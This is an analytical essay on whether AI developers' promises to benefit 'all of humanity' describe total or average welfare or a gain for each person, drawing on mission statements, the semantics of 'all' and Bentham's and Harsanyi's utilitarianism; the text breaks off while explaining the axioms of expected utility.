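# Reading AI developers' promise to benefit all of humanity as a claim about total or average welfare

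## What have AI developers promised, and what is an aggregate reading?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems promise to benefit humanity in their mission statements or corporate charters. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a legal purpose that refers to humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind says it is working to ensure that AI benefits everyone. These statements don't specify what would count as keeping the promise.

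Suppose AI leaves most people much better off and a minority much worse off. Whether the developer has kept its promise depends on what the promise means. On the aggregate reading, the developer has kept it if people's total or average welfare has risen. On the each-person reading, the developer has kept it only if every individual has benefited, so a single net loser (someone whose losses from the change exceed their gains) is enough to break it. The aggregate reading is associated with utilitarianism, the family of moral theories that judge outcomes by the sum of welfare.

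### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits file a yearly tax return that describes their mission. The Internal Revenue Service can use that description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the entries for 2016 to 2024. In the earliest, OpenAI wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to "benefit humanity as a whole", with the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". It dropped "as a whole" in 2020. In 2021 it removed the hedge "most likely to", leaving AI that "benefits humanity", and in 2022 it added "safely". For 2024 it cut the entry to one sentence, in which AGI "benefits all of humanity".

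The changes of wording in OpenAI's tax filings are not enough to show that its promise shifted from benefiting humanity as a whole to benefiting every person. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of the principles behind its work, already described the mission as AGI that "benefits all of humanity". So for several years the company used "humanity" in its tax returns and "all of humanity" on its website, apparently without seeing any conflict. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the words changed "to serve the same goal". A company has obvious reasons to describe its edits that way, but the Charter supports the claim on this narrow point.

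The 2024 edit is also weak evidence of a new concern with individuals. It added "all of" but removed the clause about wide and even distribution, the only part of the entry about how the benefits would be divided among people. Most of the criticism has concerned a different deletion, the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor whose comments Gioino reports, argues that outsiders will find it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't explicitly mention it. By the same argument, removing the distribution clause makes it hard to hold the boards accountable for how the benefits are distributed.

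The rest of the Charter does not settle the matter. OpenAI commits to the use of AGI "for the benefit of all", but also to avoiding conflicts of interest that could compromise "broad benefit", a weaker goal. It undertakes not to enable uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", and declares that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Someone with a fiduciary duty manages another party's affairs and must put that party's interests first. This duty is harder to interpret than a duty to an ordinary client because humanity could be read as one party or as several billion.

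### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Asilomar principles

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its certificate of incorporation in 2021 gave that purpose as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that every later version up to 2024 has "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. That formula survives in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public. (Trading began on 19 November, as McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports.)

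The filing also states that Anthropic's directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the public benefit purpose, and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Directors must therefore consider the interests of affected people, but they can still decide against them. This is closer to aggregation, the combining of different people's gains and losses into one overall judgement, than to a guarantee for each person. It isn't the same as adding up welfare, though, because the duty to balance doesn't require directors to choose the option with the largest total.

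*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of the body that elects part of its board, discusses externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on a third party who has not consented to it. Anthropic expected AI to create externalities of unprecedented size, including "large-scale economic disruption", and noted that the general public has no means of charging for the costs it bears. It explained that its corporate form gives directors the latitude to weigh those effects alongside stockholders' interests. That latitude allows directors to take people who lose out into account, but it is not a promise that nobody will lose out.

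In an October 2025 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's mission as ensuring "that AI benefits everyone". He then quoted Vice President JD Vance's view that AI will probably both help and hurt, and that "we" should maximise the good and minimise the bad. Amodei wrote that this "perfectly captures our view". The two aims are in tension, because minimising the bad accepts that some harm will remain, and that harm may fall on particular people. Elsewhere in the statement, he describes the beneficiaries as "the American people".

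None of this sets a measure of benefit. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports experts' view that the company's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told her that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Total or average welfare could be the measure, but Anthropic's stated purpose is also compatible with several others.

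Google DeepMind's wording varies. As of November 2026, on the page where it introduces itself, it writes of AI that "benefits everyone" and of technologies that could "improve billions of people's lives". On another page, it gives its mission as building AI responsibly "to benefit humanity". "Billions of people" is a headcount, and in a world of more than eight billion, many others could still gain nothing.

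Some of this vocabulary predates OpenAI's Charter. A conference at Asilomar in California produced the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that thousands of researchers and others later signed. Three of them concern who should benefit from AI. Under principle 14, AI should benefit and empower "as many people as possible". Under principle 15, the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly, "to benefit all of humanity". Under principle 23, superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of "all humanity rather than one state or organization".

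In *AI for the Common Good?!*, Berendt (2018) notes that these formulas differ widely. The contrast with "one state or organization" suggests to her a modest demand, roughly that giant internet companies should not collect all the benefits. The literal "all humanity" is the most demanding. "As many people as possible" falls between the two, and means little until someone specifies what is possible. Berendt adds that the wordings allow different distributions of the benefits, and that "benefit" might refer to an individual's utility, a group's utility, or values beyond either.

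People who endorsed or discussed the principles interpreted them differently. *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collects comments on principle 14. The psychologist Joshua Greene took it to mean that powerful AI is not the private property of whoever gets it first. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, wanted AI to make "all of us wealthier and healthier", which clearly describes a benefit to each person. Susan Craw, another AI researcher, agreed with the principle as long as it covers AI technologies "taken as a whole", so that a particular technology need not benefit lots of people. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought the principle implied consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, and worried about what that would permit.

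Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments, universities and other bodies, including the OpenAI Charter and the Asilomar principles. Promoting good is a principle in 41 of the 84, but the guidelines rarely define it. They also disagree about who should benefit. Private companies tended to stress benefits to customers. Among the other documents, the survey cites six that name "humanity", four that name "everyone" and two that name both, with smaller numbers naming "society", "as many people as possible" and, in one case, "all sentient creatures".

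Avoiding harm was the more common principle, appearing in 60 of the 84 documents, and some issuers hold that AI should never cause foreseeable harm. Jobin and colleagues point to a conflict between avoiding harm at all costs and balancing risks against benefits. They add that the result of a risk-benefit evaluation depends on whose well-being it serves. An issuer who adopts both a duty to benefit humanity and an absolute duty not to harm has in effect ruled out imposing losses on a few to benefit many, whereas an issuer who balances risks against benefits has left that option open.

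### Two vocabularies in the same documents

Developers often mix different kinds of language. The clearest example is Altman (2026), *Our principles*, a statement by OpenAI's chief executive from April 2026. Altman wants "a future where everyone can have an excellent life" and expects AI to "massively improve quality-of-life for everyone". This is each-person language, although "can have" is a promise of an opportunity rather than a result. He also predicts that "most people" could live more meaningful lives, aims to put AI in the hands of "as many people as possible", expects "society as a whole" to benefit, and hopes that good decisions now will "help maximize the good". He believes AI will be "hugely beneficial on the whole" but accepts a responsibility to minimise "local harms". There would be nothing to minimise if he expected no harms, so he is evidently allowing for some people to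 be harmed, at least in some respect and for some time.

Two months later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out OpenAI's plan. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America in the 1920s. They concede that many of electricity's benefits "reached people unevenly", but argue that it turned out well because by the end of the century average lifespan had risen by about 23 years and average income, after inflation, by about 50%. Someone with an aggregate reading would cite just these figures. They are weak evidence that Altman and Pachocki hold that reading, though, because statistical offices publish averages and people use them without committing to a moral theory. Altman and Pachocki also argue that ordinary life changed as access spread, which concerns how many people benefited as well as how large the benefits were.

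They also state their goals in terms of each person. They want to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", and they think everyone should have an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity. But they end by writing that OpenAI will have achieved its mission of benefiting all of humanity if AI becomes a foundation for economic opportunity "for the many", which need not include everyone.

Other OpenAI texts from 2026 follow the same pattern. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) restates its mission to benefit all of humanity and summarises the agenda's purpose as ensuring that AI "benefits society". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a stake in the company, has the same mission. One of its programmes aims to ensure that "everyone can benefit" from better treatments, and another is for "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks". OpenAI's *People must remain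 in control of the future*, from 30 November, aims to maximise "human empowerment", which may or may not track how well people's lives go.

Most likely, the writers were not choosing between the two readings. When everyone gains, the total rises too, so an optimist can switch between talking about everyone and talking about the total without noticing. The choice matters only when the promise would be kept on one reading and broken on the other, and identifying those cases requires some definitions.

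### Total, average and each person

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, whether that consists in pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, health and friendship, or some mixture. In a population of *n* people with welfare levels *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ, total welfare is the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ, and average welfare is that sum divided by *n*. If the same people exist in every outcome, total and average welfare rank the outcomes identically, so a developer need not say which it means.

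Economists use the term social welfare function for a rule that turns everyone's welfare levels into a ranking of outcomes. Such a rule might rank outcomes by total welfare or by the welfare of the worst-off person, and the two can give opposite rankings. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Identifying one doesn't require adding up welfare across people, only comparing each person's welfare before and after the change.

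The aggregate reading has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a developer keeps its promise if total welfare ends up higher than it would otherwise have been. In the strong form, the developer keeps it only if total welfare is as high as any available course of action could have made it. "Benefits humanity" suggests the weak form, and "maximize the good" suggests the strong one. The each-person reading compares each person's welfare, *w*, with and without the change, and requires every person to gain.

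All of these need a baseline, which the phrase "benefits humanity" does not specify. If a worker's welfare rises by two points with AI but would have risen by ten without it, she is better off than today but worse off than she would have been. The natural baseline for a claim about what AI does for people is how they would have fared without it.

### The ten-person case

Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 50 and will stay at 50 unless a developer carries out one of two plans. Plan A raises nine of them to 60 and lowers the tenth to 20. Plan B raises all ten to 54. This comparison relies on the assumption that a point of welfare is the same size in one life as in another. Philosophers and economists dispute that assumption, but no one can add up welfare without an assumption like it.

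| | Nine people | Tenth person | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 50 each | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Plan A | 60 each | 20 | 560 | 56 |
| Plan B | 54 each | 54 | 540 | 54 |

Under Plan A, nine people gain 10 points each and one person loses 30, for a net gain of 60. Under Plan B, all ten people gain 4 points each, for a total of 40. Plan A is better by sum or average, but only Plan B benefits everyone.

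On the weak aggregate reading, both plans fulfill the promise, because 560 and 540 are both more than 500. A developer with this reading can choose either plan. If it chooses A, it can tell the person at 20 that it has kept its promise.

The strong reading is much more demanding. If A and B are the only plans available, a developer who picks B has broken its promise, because B yields 540 points and A yields 560. This is so even though B makes all ten people better off. It would be strange to read that into the words "benefits all of humanity". An argument that the developers' language permits the weak reading therefore does not establish the strong one.

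The each-person reading also rules out some plans that harm no one. If Plan A instead left the tenth person at 50 while the other nine rose to 60, the total would be 590 and no one would be worse off, making the change a Pareto improvement. It would still fail the each-person test because the tenth person would gain nothing. Missing out is a lesser grievance than losing 30 points, so someone might reasonably expect developers to leave no one worse off without requiring them to make everyone better off.

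"As many people as possible", the Asilomar formula that Altman also uses, sets yet another standard, the number of people who benefit. In the ten-person case it favours B, which benefits all ten people rather than nine. But a plan that raises nine people from 50 to 51 and lowers the tenth from 50 to 20 benefits nine out of ten while reducing total welfare from 500 to 479. A developer can therefore benefit most people without raising total welfare, and vice versa.

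Lin's worry about principle 14, as Conn reports it, was that consequentialist thinking might approve severe harm to a small group for the sake of "a net increase in overall happiness". That description fits Plan A judged by its sum, but principle 14 does not mention a sum, and a developer who followed it to the letter would choose B. However, a count of beneficiaries shows only that the tenth person is not among them, and it is the same whether she ends up at 49 or at 20.

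An average is similarly flawed as evidence, because it doesn't show how each person fared. Average welfare in the ten-person world rose from 50 to 56, but no one's welfare rose by six points. Nine people gained ten points each, and one lost thirty. Likewise, the rise in average lifespan and income that Altman and Pachocki credit in large part to electricity could have happened whether every American gained or some lost badly. Finding out which would require data on individuals.

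## Does the word "all" allow a claim about humanity's total?

A predicate is the part of a sentence that describes its subject, such as "smiled" in "the children smiled". Linguists call "smiled" distributive because it is true of a group only if it is true of each member. If the children smiled, every child smiled. A collective predicate can be true of a group without being true of its members. If the children gathered in the hall, it doesn't follow that each child gathered, and it is hard to say what that would mean. Champollion (2021), in *Advanced Mereology for Linguists*, uses the word "each" to tell the two apart. "Three boys each read a book" is fine, but "three boys each met" is not. Many predicates work both ways. "The girls built a raft" can mean that they built one together or one each.

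"Benefit" passes the "each" test, since a drug can benefit each patient. But it also applies to groups. "The reform benefited the city" can be true even though the reform ruined some of the city's landlords. The speaker might mean that the city as an institution is better off, with higher revenue and less debt. She might also mean that most residents gained, or that the residents' gains added up to more than their losses. So nothing about the verb prevents a developer from using "benefits humanity" to mean that humanity's total welfare goes up. (The institutional sense is harder to apply to humanity, which has no treasury, though preventing human extinction might count.)

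### What "all" adds

The linguistic case against the aggregate reading depends mostly on the word "all". Križ and Spector (2020), in *Interpreting plural predication*, imagine that Mary has a list of books to read for an exam and reads all of them except one that would help her little. It would be fine to report that Mary read the books on the list, but false to say that she read all the books on the list. Linguists call the first report's tolerance of exceptions non-maximality, and adding "all" removes it.

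Adding "all" also changes the meaning of a negated sentence. "Mary didn't read the books" suggests that she read none of them, or almost none, whereas "Mary didn't read all the books" is true if she skipped even one. Plurals without "all" tend to mean "all" when affirmed and "none" when denied, a tendency known as homogeneity. If Mary read half the books, it seems wrong to say that she read them and also wrong to say that she didn't.

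*Homogeneity effects in natural language semantics* (Križ 2019) reports experimental evidence of the gap. Križ and Chemla asked people whether sentences such as "every boy found his presents" were completely true, completely false or neither. A significant share of participants chose "neither" in the cases where the theory predicts a gap, such as when one boy had found all his presents and the others had found half of theirs. When the sentence contained "all their presents" instead, participants did not choose "neither".

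People tolerate different exceptions depending on what matters in the conversation. In one of Križ's examples, every professor on a panel is smiling at a job talk except Professor Smith, who never smiles. Someone can still report that the professors are smiling, because nobody can learn anything about the talk from Smith's expression. But "all the professors are smiling" is false. Križ and Spector explain the difference by proposing that a plural sentence has several candidate interpretations, some stricter than others, and that only those relevant in the context count. Sæbø (2024), in *On the Meaning of "all" and "whole"*, illustrates the theory with four movers and a piano that takes three people to lift. If the only question is how the piano will get onto its dolly, "the movers are going to lift the piano" is true even if one of them stands aside. With "all the movers", the sentence has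 to be true on every candidate interpretation, including the one that involves all four.

### The negation test

These examples are about particular books and people, but Guerrini (2026), in *Distributive kind predication*, extends the pattern to whole kinds. On this analysis, "lions hunt" can mean nearly the same as "the lions of the entire world hunt", and "all" again removes both the exceptions and the "none" reading under negation. Applying the pattern to humanity and to the verb "benefit" is this report's own extrapolation.

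Suppose AGI has arrived and, as in Plan A of the ten-person case, nine-tenths of people are better off and the rest are much worse off. "AGI did not benefit humanity" sounds wrong, or at least badly misleading, because it suggests that hardly anyone gained. "AGI did not benefit all of humanity" sounds true, which is the same contrast as with Mary's books. This is awkward for the aggregate reading. If "benefits all of humanity" were a claim about total welfare, its negation would be false here, since the total has risen. Yet most English speakers would probably accept the negation and point to the people who lost. That is an intuitive judgement about an invented sentence, not an experimental result, but readers can compare it with their own.

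Without "all", a claim can be acceptable despite exceptions, provided they make no difference to the question at hand. People can accept "Mary read the books" even if she skipped one, as long as it made no difference to her exam. They can accept "AGI benefits humanity" on the same condition, but whether someone who has lost her livelihood makes a difference depends on who is asking and why. A few thousand such people might not change a government's decision about whether AGI was worth permitting, but they would be exactly the people it had to consider when deciding whom to compensate. Ignoring an exception is also different from aggregation. Someone who says "the professors are smiling" when one is frowning has ignored the frown, not weighed it against the smiles. A listener who accepts "AGI benefits humanity" despite some losers may likewise be ignoring them rather than accepting a claim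 about total welfare.

Part of this evidence is open to dispute. Sæbø cites Sbardolini's argument that non-maximality and homogeneity pattern differently, and suggests that the "none" reading often comes from an assumption that a group's members will behave alike. For example, observers who expect geese either to migrate together or to fly about casually will take "the geese are not honking" to be about the whole flock. If Sæbø is right, "AGI did not benefit humanity" may sound like "nobody gained" only because people expect AGI to be good for everyone or bad for everyone. The other half of the test is unaffected, since "AGI did not benefit all of humanity" would still be true if some people missed out.

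### Lifting rocks and weighing screws

"All" need not mean "each". The sentence "All the children lifted the rock", an example Sæbø takes from Fodor, can be true when no child could have moved the rock alone. By analogy, AGI might benefit all people together without benefiting each of them.

The analogy fails when someone is made worse off. Križ considers "all the boys are performing *Hamlet*", which some speakers accept as a description of a single joint production. Even then, the sentence is false if only some of the boys are in the play. "All" therefore requires every member to take part in some way, even when the predicate is collective. Likewise, "all the children lifted the rock" is false if one child only watched. A net loser fits the claim even less well than that child, because a loss reduces humanity's total, much as a child sitting on the rock would make it harder for the others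 to lift.

Sentences about totals give the aggregate reading better support. Sæbø found "All the screws weigh a little over 9 lbs" on a shopping site, where it refers to the screws' combined weight. Linguists disagree about how freely "all" permits this reading. In *A unified semantics for distributive and non-distributive universal quantifiers across languages*, Haslinger, Hien and colleagues (2023) hold that "all the boys ate 20 sausages in total" can be true if the boys ate twenty between them. Champollion denies that "all the safari participants saw thirty zebras" can mean they saw thirty between them, although he accepts that reading for "three safari participants saw thirty zebras". Both note that speakers vary in what they accept with "all".

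"Humanity" is a singular noun, so the closest comparison may be with words like "water". Dobrovie-Sorin (2014), in *Collective quantification and the homogeneity constraint*, accepts "all the water is liquid", which is true of the parts of the water, but rejects "all the water weighs one ton", which is true only of the total. If the same constraint applied to "all of humanity", the phrase would be poorly suited to a claim about total welfare. But people do use sentences of the kind she rejects. Sæbø quotes one from a web forum, "all the wood cost me about 70 bucks plus nails". Such usage makes it hard to argue that English grammar forbids totals after "all".

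Still, the sentences about the screws and the wood differ from the claim about AGI in two ways that matter. Both sentences include a quantity, nine pounds or seventy dollars, which prompts the listener to add, while "benefits" gives no quantity. And no screw has a negative weight, whereas AGI could leave some people worse off. A fairer comparison would be an investor with five shares, four of which rose a little while the fifth collapsed, leaving her slightly ahead. She could say that all her shares together made money, but she would be lying about the fifth if she left out "together."

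The collective reading here seems to come from the word "together", which fits Champollion's observation that "together" can make such a reading available with "all", as in "all the data together are pretty compelling". OpenAI's mission contains no such word. English can also express claims about averages. Kennedy and Stanley, in *What an Average Semantics Needs*, analyse "the average American has 2.3 children" as a claim about amounts rather than about any individual. A developer who wanted to promise a higher average could say so as directly.

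### The whole of humanity, and its parts

Singular nouns produce the same gap as plurals. Križ notes that when a wall is half red and half bare, people will accept neither that the wall is painted red nor that it isn't. Saying "the whole wall" removes the gap, much as "all" does for books. But Sæbø distinguishes two senses of "whole". The universal sense means something like "all the parts of", so a sailor who regalvanises the whole chain regalvanises all its links. The integrity sense means that the thing is an intact unit, as when a restaurant serves a whole fish.

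OpenAI's original phrase, "humanity as a whole", is closer to the integrity sense. One can call a merger good for the company as a whole while admitting that it was terrible for the accounts department. "All of humanity" is closer to the universal sense, so on wording alone the current mission supports the aggregate reading less than the 2016 one did. Sæbø discusses neither phrase, and he would probably not think the choice between "all of" and "the whole of" matters much, since he regards the English distinction between "all" and "whole" as superficial. Icelandic, Hebrew and Ukrainian use one word for both.

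Even in the universal sense, someone has to decide what the parts of humanity are. They could be people, but they could also be nations, classes or generations. The phrase "all of humanity" doesn't quite settle this, as "every person" would.

Champollion's theory of "all" gives this ambiguity some theoretical support. He calls "all" an "almost distributive" word because it distributes a predicate over the members of a group, but not necessarily down to single individuals. On his account, "all" requires that the event can be divided into events of the same kind, each with few participants compared with the whole. We can say "all the students gathered" but not "each student gathered", because when a crowd gathers, small groups within it gather too, but no individual does. Nobody says that all the students were numerous, because no small group within a numerous crowd is itself numerous.

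Champollion typically has pairs or triples in mind, but he defines smallness relatively, and a country of eighty million is small compared with eight billion people, at one per cent. If the theory carries over to missions, then "AGI benefits all of humanity" could be true because AGI benefits every country, or every social class, even if each has net losers. Champollion doesn't apply his theory this way himself, and doing so requires that "benefit" apply to groups. When the predicate applies to individuals, he treats "all" as fully distributive, so if all the boys smiled, each boy smiled.

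If any grouping will do, the subgroup reading is hardly stricter than the aggregate one. In Plan A, one person loses 30 points and the other nine gain 10 each. The loser and one winner together lose 20 points, while the loser and three winners break even. With four winners the group gains 10, so the ten people can form two groups of five that both gain in total. Each of those groups is half the population, but in a population of eight billion with the same proportions, one could sort everyone into groups of nine winners and one loser, each tiny relative to the population and better off in total.

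The groups probably can't be arbitrary. Champollion discusses a shop display of two pairs of shoes, with a $50 price tag on each pair. "The shoes cost $50" is acceptable there because shops sell shoes in pairs, and readings like this one generally need a context that makes the groups salient. Countries and classes are salient groups, unlike sets of nine winners and a loser. Another problem is that Champollion's requirement covers every event that the predicate describes, and a rise in total welfare can't always be divided into rises for smaller groups. If one person loses so much that only everyone else's combined gains outweigh her loss, no smaller group that includes her is better off in total.

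With the groupings people actually use, such as countries, the subgroup reading is a distinct intermediate standard. A developer whose technology enriched most countries but impoverished one would raise the total, perhaps by a great deal, but would not benefit every country.

### Some benefit or a net benefit

Replacing "all of humanity" with "every person" would remove the uncertainty about groups but not about "benefit". Križ points out that homogeneity can come in layers. "All the books are intelligently written" allows no exceptions among the books, but if every book has both brilliant and stupid chapters, the sentence is neither clearly true nor clearly false. By analogy, "AGI benefits everyone" allows no exceptions among people but leaves open how much of each person's life has to go better.

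An illustrator might lose most of her income to image generators but get quick, accurate advice from a chatbot about a skin rash. AI would then have given her some benefit without leaving her better off on balance. Likewise, the person who loses 30 points in Plan A might have gained 5 points from cheaper medicine and lost 35 with her job. Both cases are compatible with a promise to give each person some benefit, but they would break a promise to leave each person better off on balance.

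Ordinary usage favours the stronger promise, at least when the sentence is about a whole package. A woman can truthfully say that a tax cut benefited her even if spending cuts in the same budget cost her more, but she would not say that the budget benefited her. OpenAI's mission is about AGI itself rather than one of its uses, so AGI is more like the budget than the tax cut.

The weaker promise would also be suspiciously easy to keep. Altman and Pachocki's plan to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI would fulfill it for anyone who found a single use for the AGI, even if they had lost their job in the meantime. The weaker promise is not a version of the aggregate reading either, because everyone could receive some small benefit while total welfare fell.

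### Does anyone mean "all" literally?

Mission statements are slogans, and nobody drafts them with close attention to semantics, which is a good reason not to treat the choice of "all" as proof of what OpenAI's founders had in mind. But by putting its mission in its tax returns and declaring a fiduciary duty to humanity, the company has invited people to hold it to the words. Loose wording also doesn't support the aggregate reading, because words too loose to count as a promise to each person are too loose to count as a promise of a larger total.

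Some evidence suggests that "all" encourages people to think about groups. In *The mental representation of universal quantifiers*, Knowlton, Pietroski and colleagues (2021) showed people displays of dots, asked them to judge sentences such as "each big dot is blue" or the equivalent with "all" or "every", and then asked how many big dots there had been. Participants gave better estimates after "all" or "every" than after "each", which suggests that "each" had led them to think about the dots one at a time. Perhaps "all of humanity" makes people think of a crowd rather than eight billion separate people, which would help explain why writers switch so easily between talking about everyone and talking about society as a whole. But the sentences in the experiment were true in exactly the same circumstances, and a single big yellow dot made "all the big dots are blue" false however people pictured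 the dots.

Another reply is that listeners routinely take words like "all" and "everyone" to cover a limited group. When a host says that everyone has arrived, she means her guests. Developers might similarly mean everyone their technology reaches. However, "all of humanity" is an odd phrase to use for a smaller group. And even if the group is smaller, a developer can't exclude people from it just because AGI made them worse off, any more than the host can leave out a guest just because he hasn't arrived.

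The best reply is that a literal "every" is too demanding for anyone to mean. AGI would change the working lives of billions of people, and at least one of them would almost certainly end up worse off. OpenAI's leaders know this, so a charitable listener will assume that they mean something weaker than they say. This reply seems right, because people often exaggerate with "all" and "everyone", and a promise that fails if even one person is worse off gives little guidance on how to act.

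But someone who says that everybody in the village knows a story, and then meets a villager who doesn't, will retreat to "nearly everybody", not to the claim that the village's total knowledge of the story is high. Similarly, the natural ways to weaken "benefits all of humanity" are to say that nearly everyone gains, that everyone gets a fair chance to gain, or that no large group loses out. These claims all still depend on how particular people or groups fare, and total welfare needn't track any of them. If one person in every ten gains 100 points and the other nine lose 10 each, their total rises by 10, but nobody would say that this benefits nearly all of humanity.

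## Why read the promise as one about total or average welfare?

The best case for the aggregate reading comes from ethics rather than from the promise's wording. If a promise to benefit all of humanity can't literally mean that every person will gain, a listener can ask which similar promise would be most worth making. Utilitarians answer that a developer should weigh everyone's welfare equally and do as much good as it can.

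### Whose welfare counts

The word "all" might specify whose welfare counts rather than who has to gain. John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, with the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". On this view, a developer that works to benefit all of humanity has to give equal weight to everyone's gains and losses, whether they are a shareholder in San Francisco or a street vendor in Lagos. Under Plan A of the ten-person case, it would have to subtract the tenth person's loss of 30 from the others' gain of 90, because ignoring her loss would mean not counting her as part of humanity.

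Some of the developers' language fits this view well. The Asilomar principle that contrasts "all humanity" with "one state or organization" is about whom the developers of superintelligence should work for. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to the use of AGI "for the benefit of all", and people often use that phrase for institutions that can't please everybody. For example, the trustees of a park that exists for the benefit of all residents may close a path one resident walks every day, provided they give her convenience the same weight as anyone else's.

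This reading fits less well when "benefits" is the main verb, as in OpenAI's mission. A hospital may consider every patient on its waiting list equally when it allocates a kidney, but only one patient benefits.

Counting people equally doesn't require adding up their welfare, either. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) defines impartiality as the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. By that principle, Plan A would be just as good if the first person ended up at 20 instead of the tenth. But a rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person is impartial too, and it favours Plan B, so the case for a sum needs more than impartiality.

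### When someone will lose whatever happens

There is also a practical reason for this reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), few government decisions serve interests that everyone shares, perhaps only those on national defence and a framework of individual rights, and most others require unequal sacrifices. If the same goes for a technology as far-reaching as AGI, every available course of action will fail the test of benefiting each person, and that test can't rank the failures.

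Suppose Plan B is unavailable, but the developer can redesign Plan A so that the tenth person falls to 40 instead of 20. Both versions leave that person worse off, so both break a promise to benefit each person. But the redesign raises the sum from 560 to 580, so a promise about total welfare gives the developer a reason to prefer it.

Other measures, such as the size of the largest loss, would also favour the redesign. But on that measure alone, a cure for a million people would be worse than no cure if it gave one other person a headache. A sum reflects both how much people gain or lose and how many people are affected. Any rule that trades losses off against gains shares this advantage, including rules that give losses extra weight.

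### Bentham's phrase and his second thoughts

Bentham used the slogan most people associate with utilitarianism, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", in *A Fragment on Government* (1776). Burns (2005) traces its history in *Happiness and Utility*. Bentham most likely took it from a 1768 English translation of the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria's treatise on crime and punishment. Beccaria's Italian is closer to the greatest happiness *divided among* the greatest number, which is partly a claim about distribution. The slogan then almost disappeared from Bentham's published work for more than forty years. His best-known book, *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, uses the "principle of utility" instead.

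The slogan came back in the manuscripts of the 1810s and in print from 1820. By then Bentham was a radical democrat who thought that nearly every country consisted of a "ruling few" and a "subject many". Burns suggests that the slogan suited his politics, because accusing rulers of pursuing their own happiness was far more effective than accusing them of violating the principle of utility.

In August 1822 Bentham compared the slogan with a wording much like OpenAI's. He wrote that the proper end of government was the greatest happiness of *all* the individuals in the community. He thought this wording would be enough if nobody's happiness ever came at the expense of anyone else's. But because people's happiness is always liable to compete, he thought it necessary to say "the greatest number" for cases of conflict.

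By 1829 Bentham had turned against the formula. He argued that a policy considering only the majority's feelings would reduce the community's "aggregate stock" of happiness, most plainly when the minority was nearly as large as the majority. The formula would justify the majority in enslaving Catholics in Great Britain or Protestants in Ireland. He therefore dropped "of the greatest number" and kept "the greatest happiness principle".

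Bentham found that the slogan could leave the minority out of the sum, and he corrected it by including them. This gives minorities no protection beyond having their losses counted. Suppose six of our ten people gain 10 points each by making the other four lose 30 each. The majority gains 60 points but the minority loses 120, so the total falls by 60. Under Bentham's revised principle, this policy is wrong. Under Plan A, the minority is a single person, the majority gains 90 points, and the total rises by 60 even after counting her loss in full. Bentham's argument of 1829 therefore gives no reason to reject Plan A.

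Bentham did have other reasons to be wary of policies like Plan A. He held that losing something usually hurts a person more than gaining it would please someone else, and that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Both beliefs count against policies that ruin a few people to enrich others, because they make the losses larger in the sum. He also wrote that "the interest of everybody is sacred, or the interest of nobody", which sounds much more like a promise to each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes him to mean that neither individuals nor governments may violate anyone's basic security. If so, he thought some losses must not be imposed, and it isn't obvious that adding up welfare can explain why.

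### An equal chance of being anyone

Bentham told his readers to add up people's pleasures and pains. Greaves (2017) points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never justified adding them rather than combining them in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi tried to supply that justification in the 1950s.

Harsanyi relied on expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Suppose someone likes bananas most, coconuts least and strawberries somewhere in between. We can give the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut, the strawberry has a utility of 0.8. The value of any gamble is its expected utility, which we find by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding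 up the products.

Such numbers exist if her preferences obey four axioms. She can compare any two prospects (completeness), and if she ranks one above a second and the second above a third, she ranks the first above the third (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of some third prospect into each of two prospects doesn't change which she prefers (independence). And if she prefers one prospect to a second and the second to a third, she prefers some gamble between the first and third to the second, and prefers the second to some other gamble between them (continuity).

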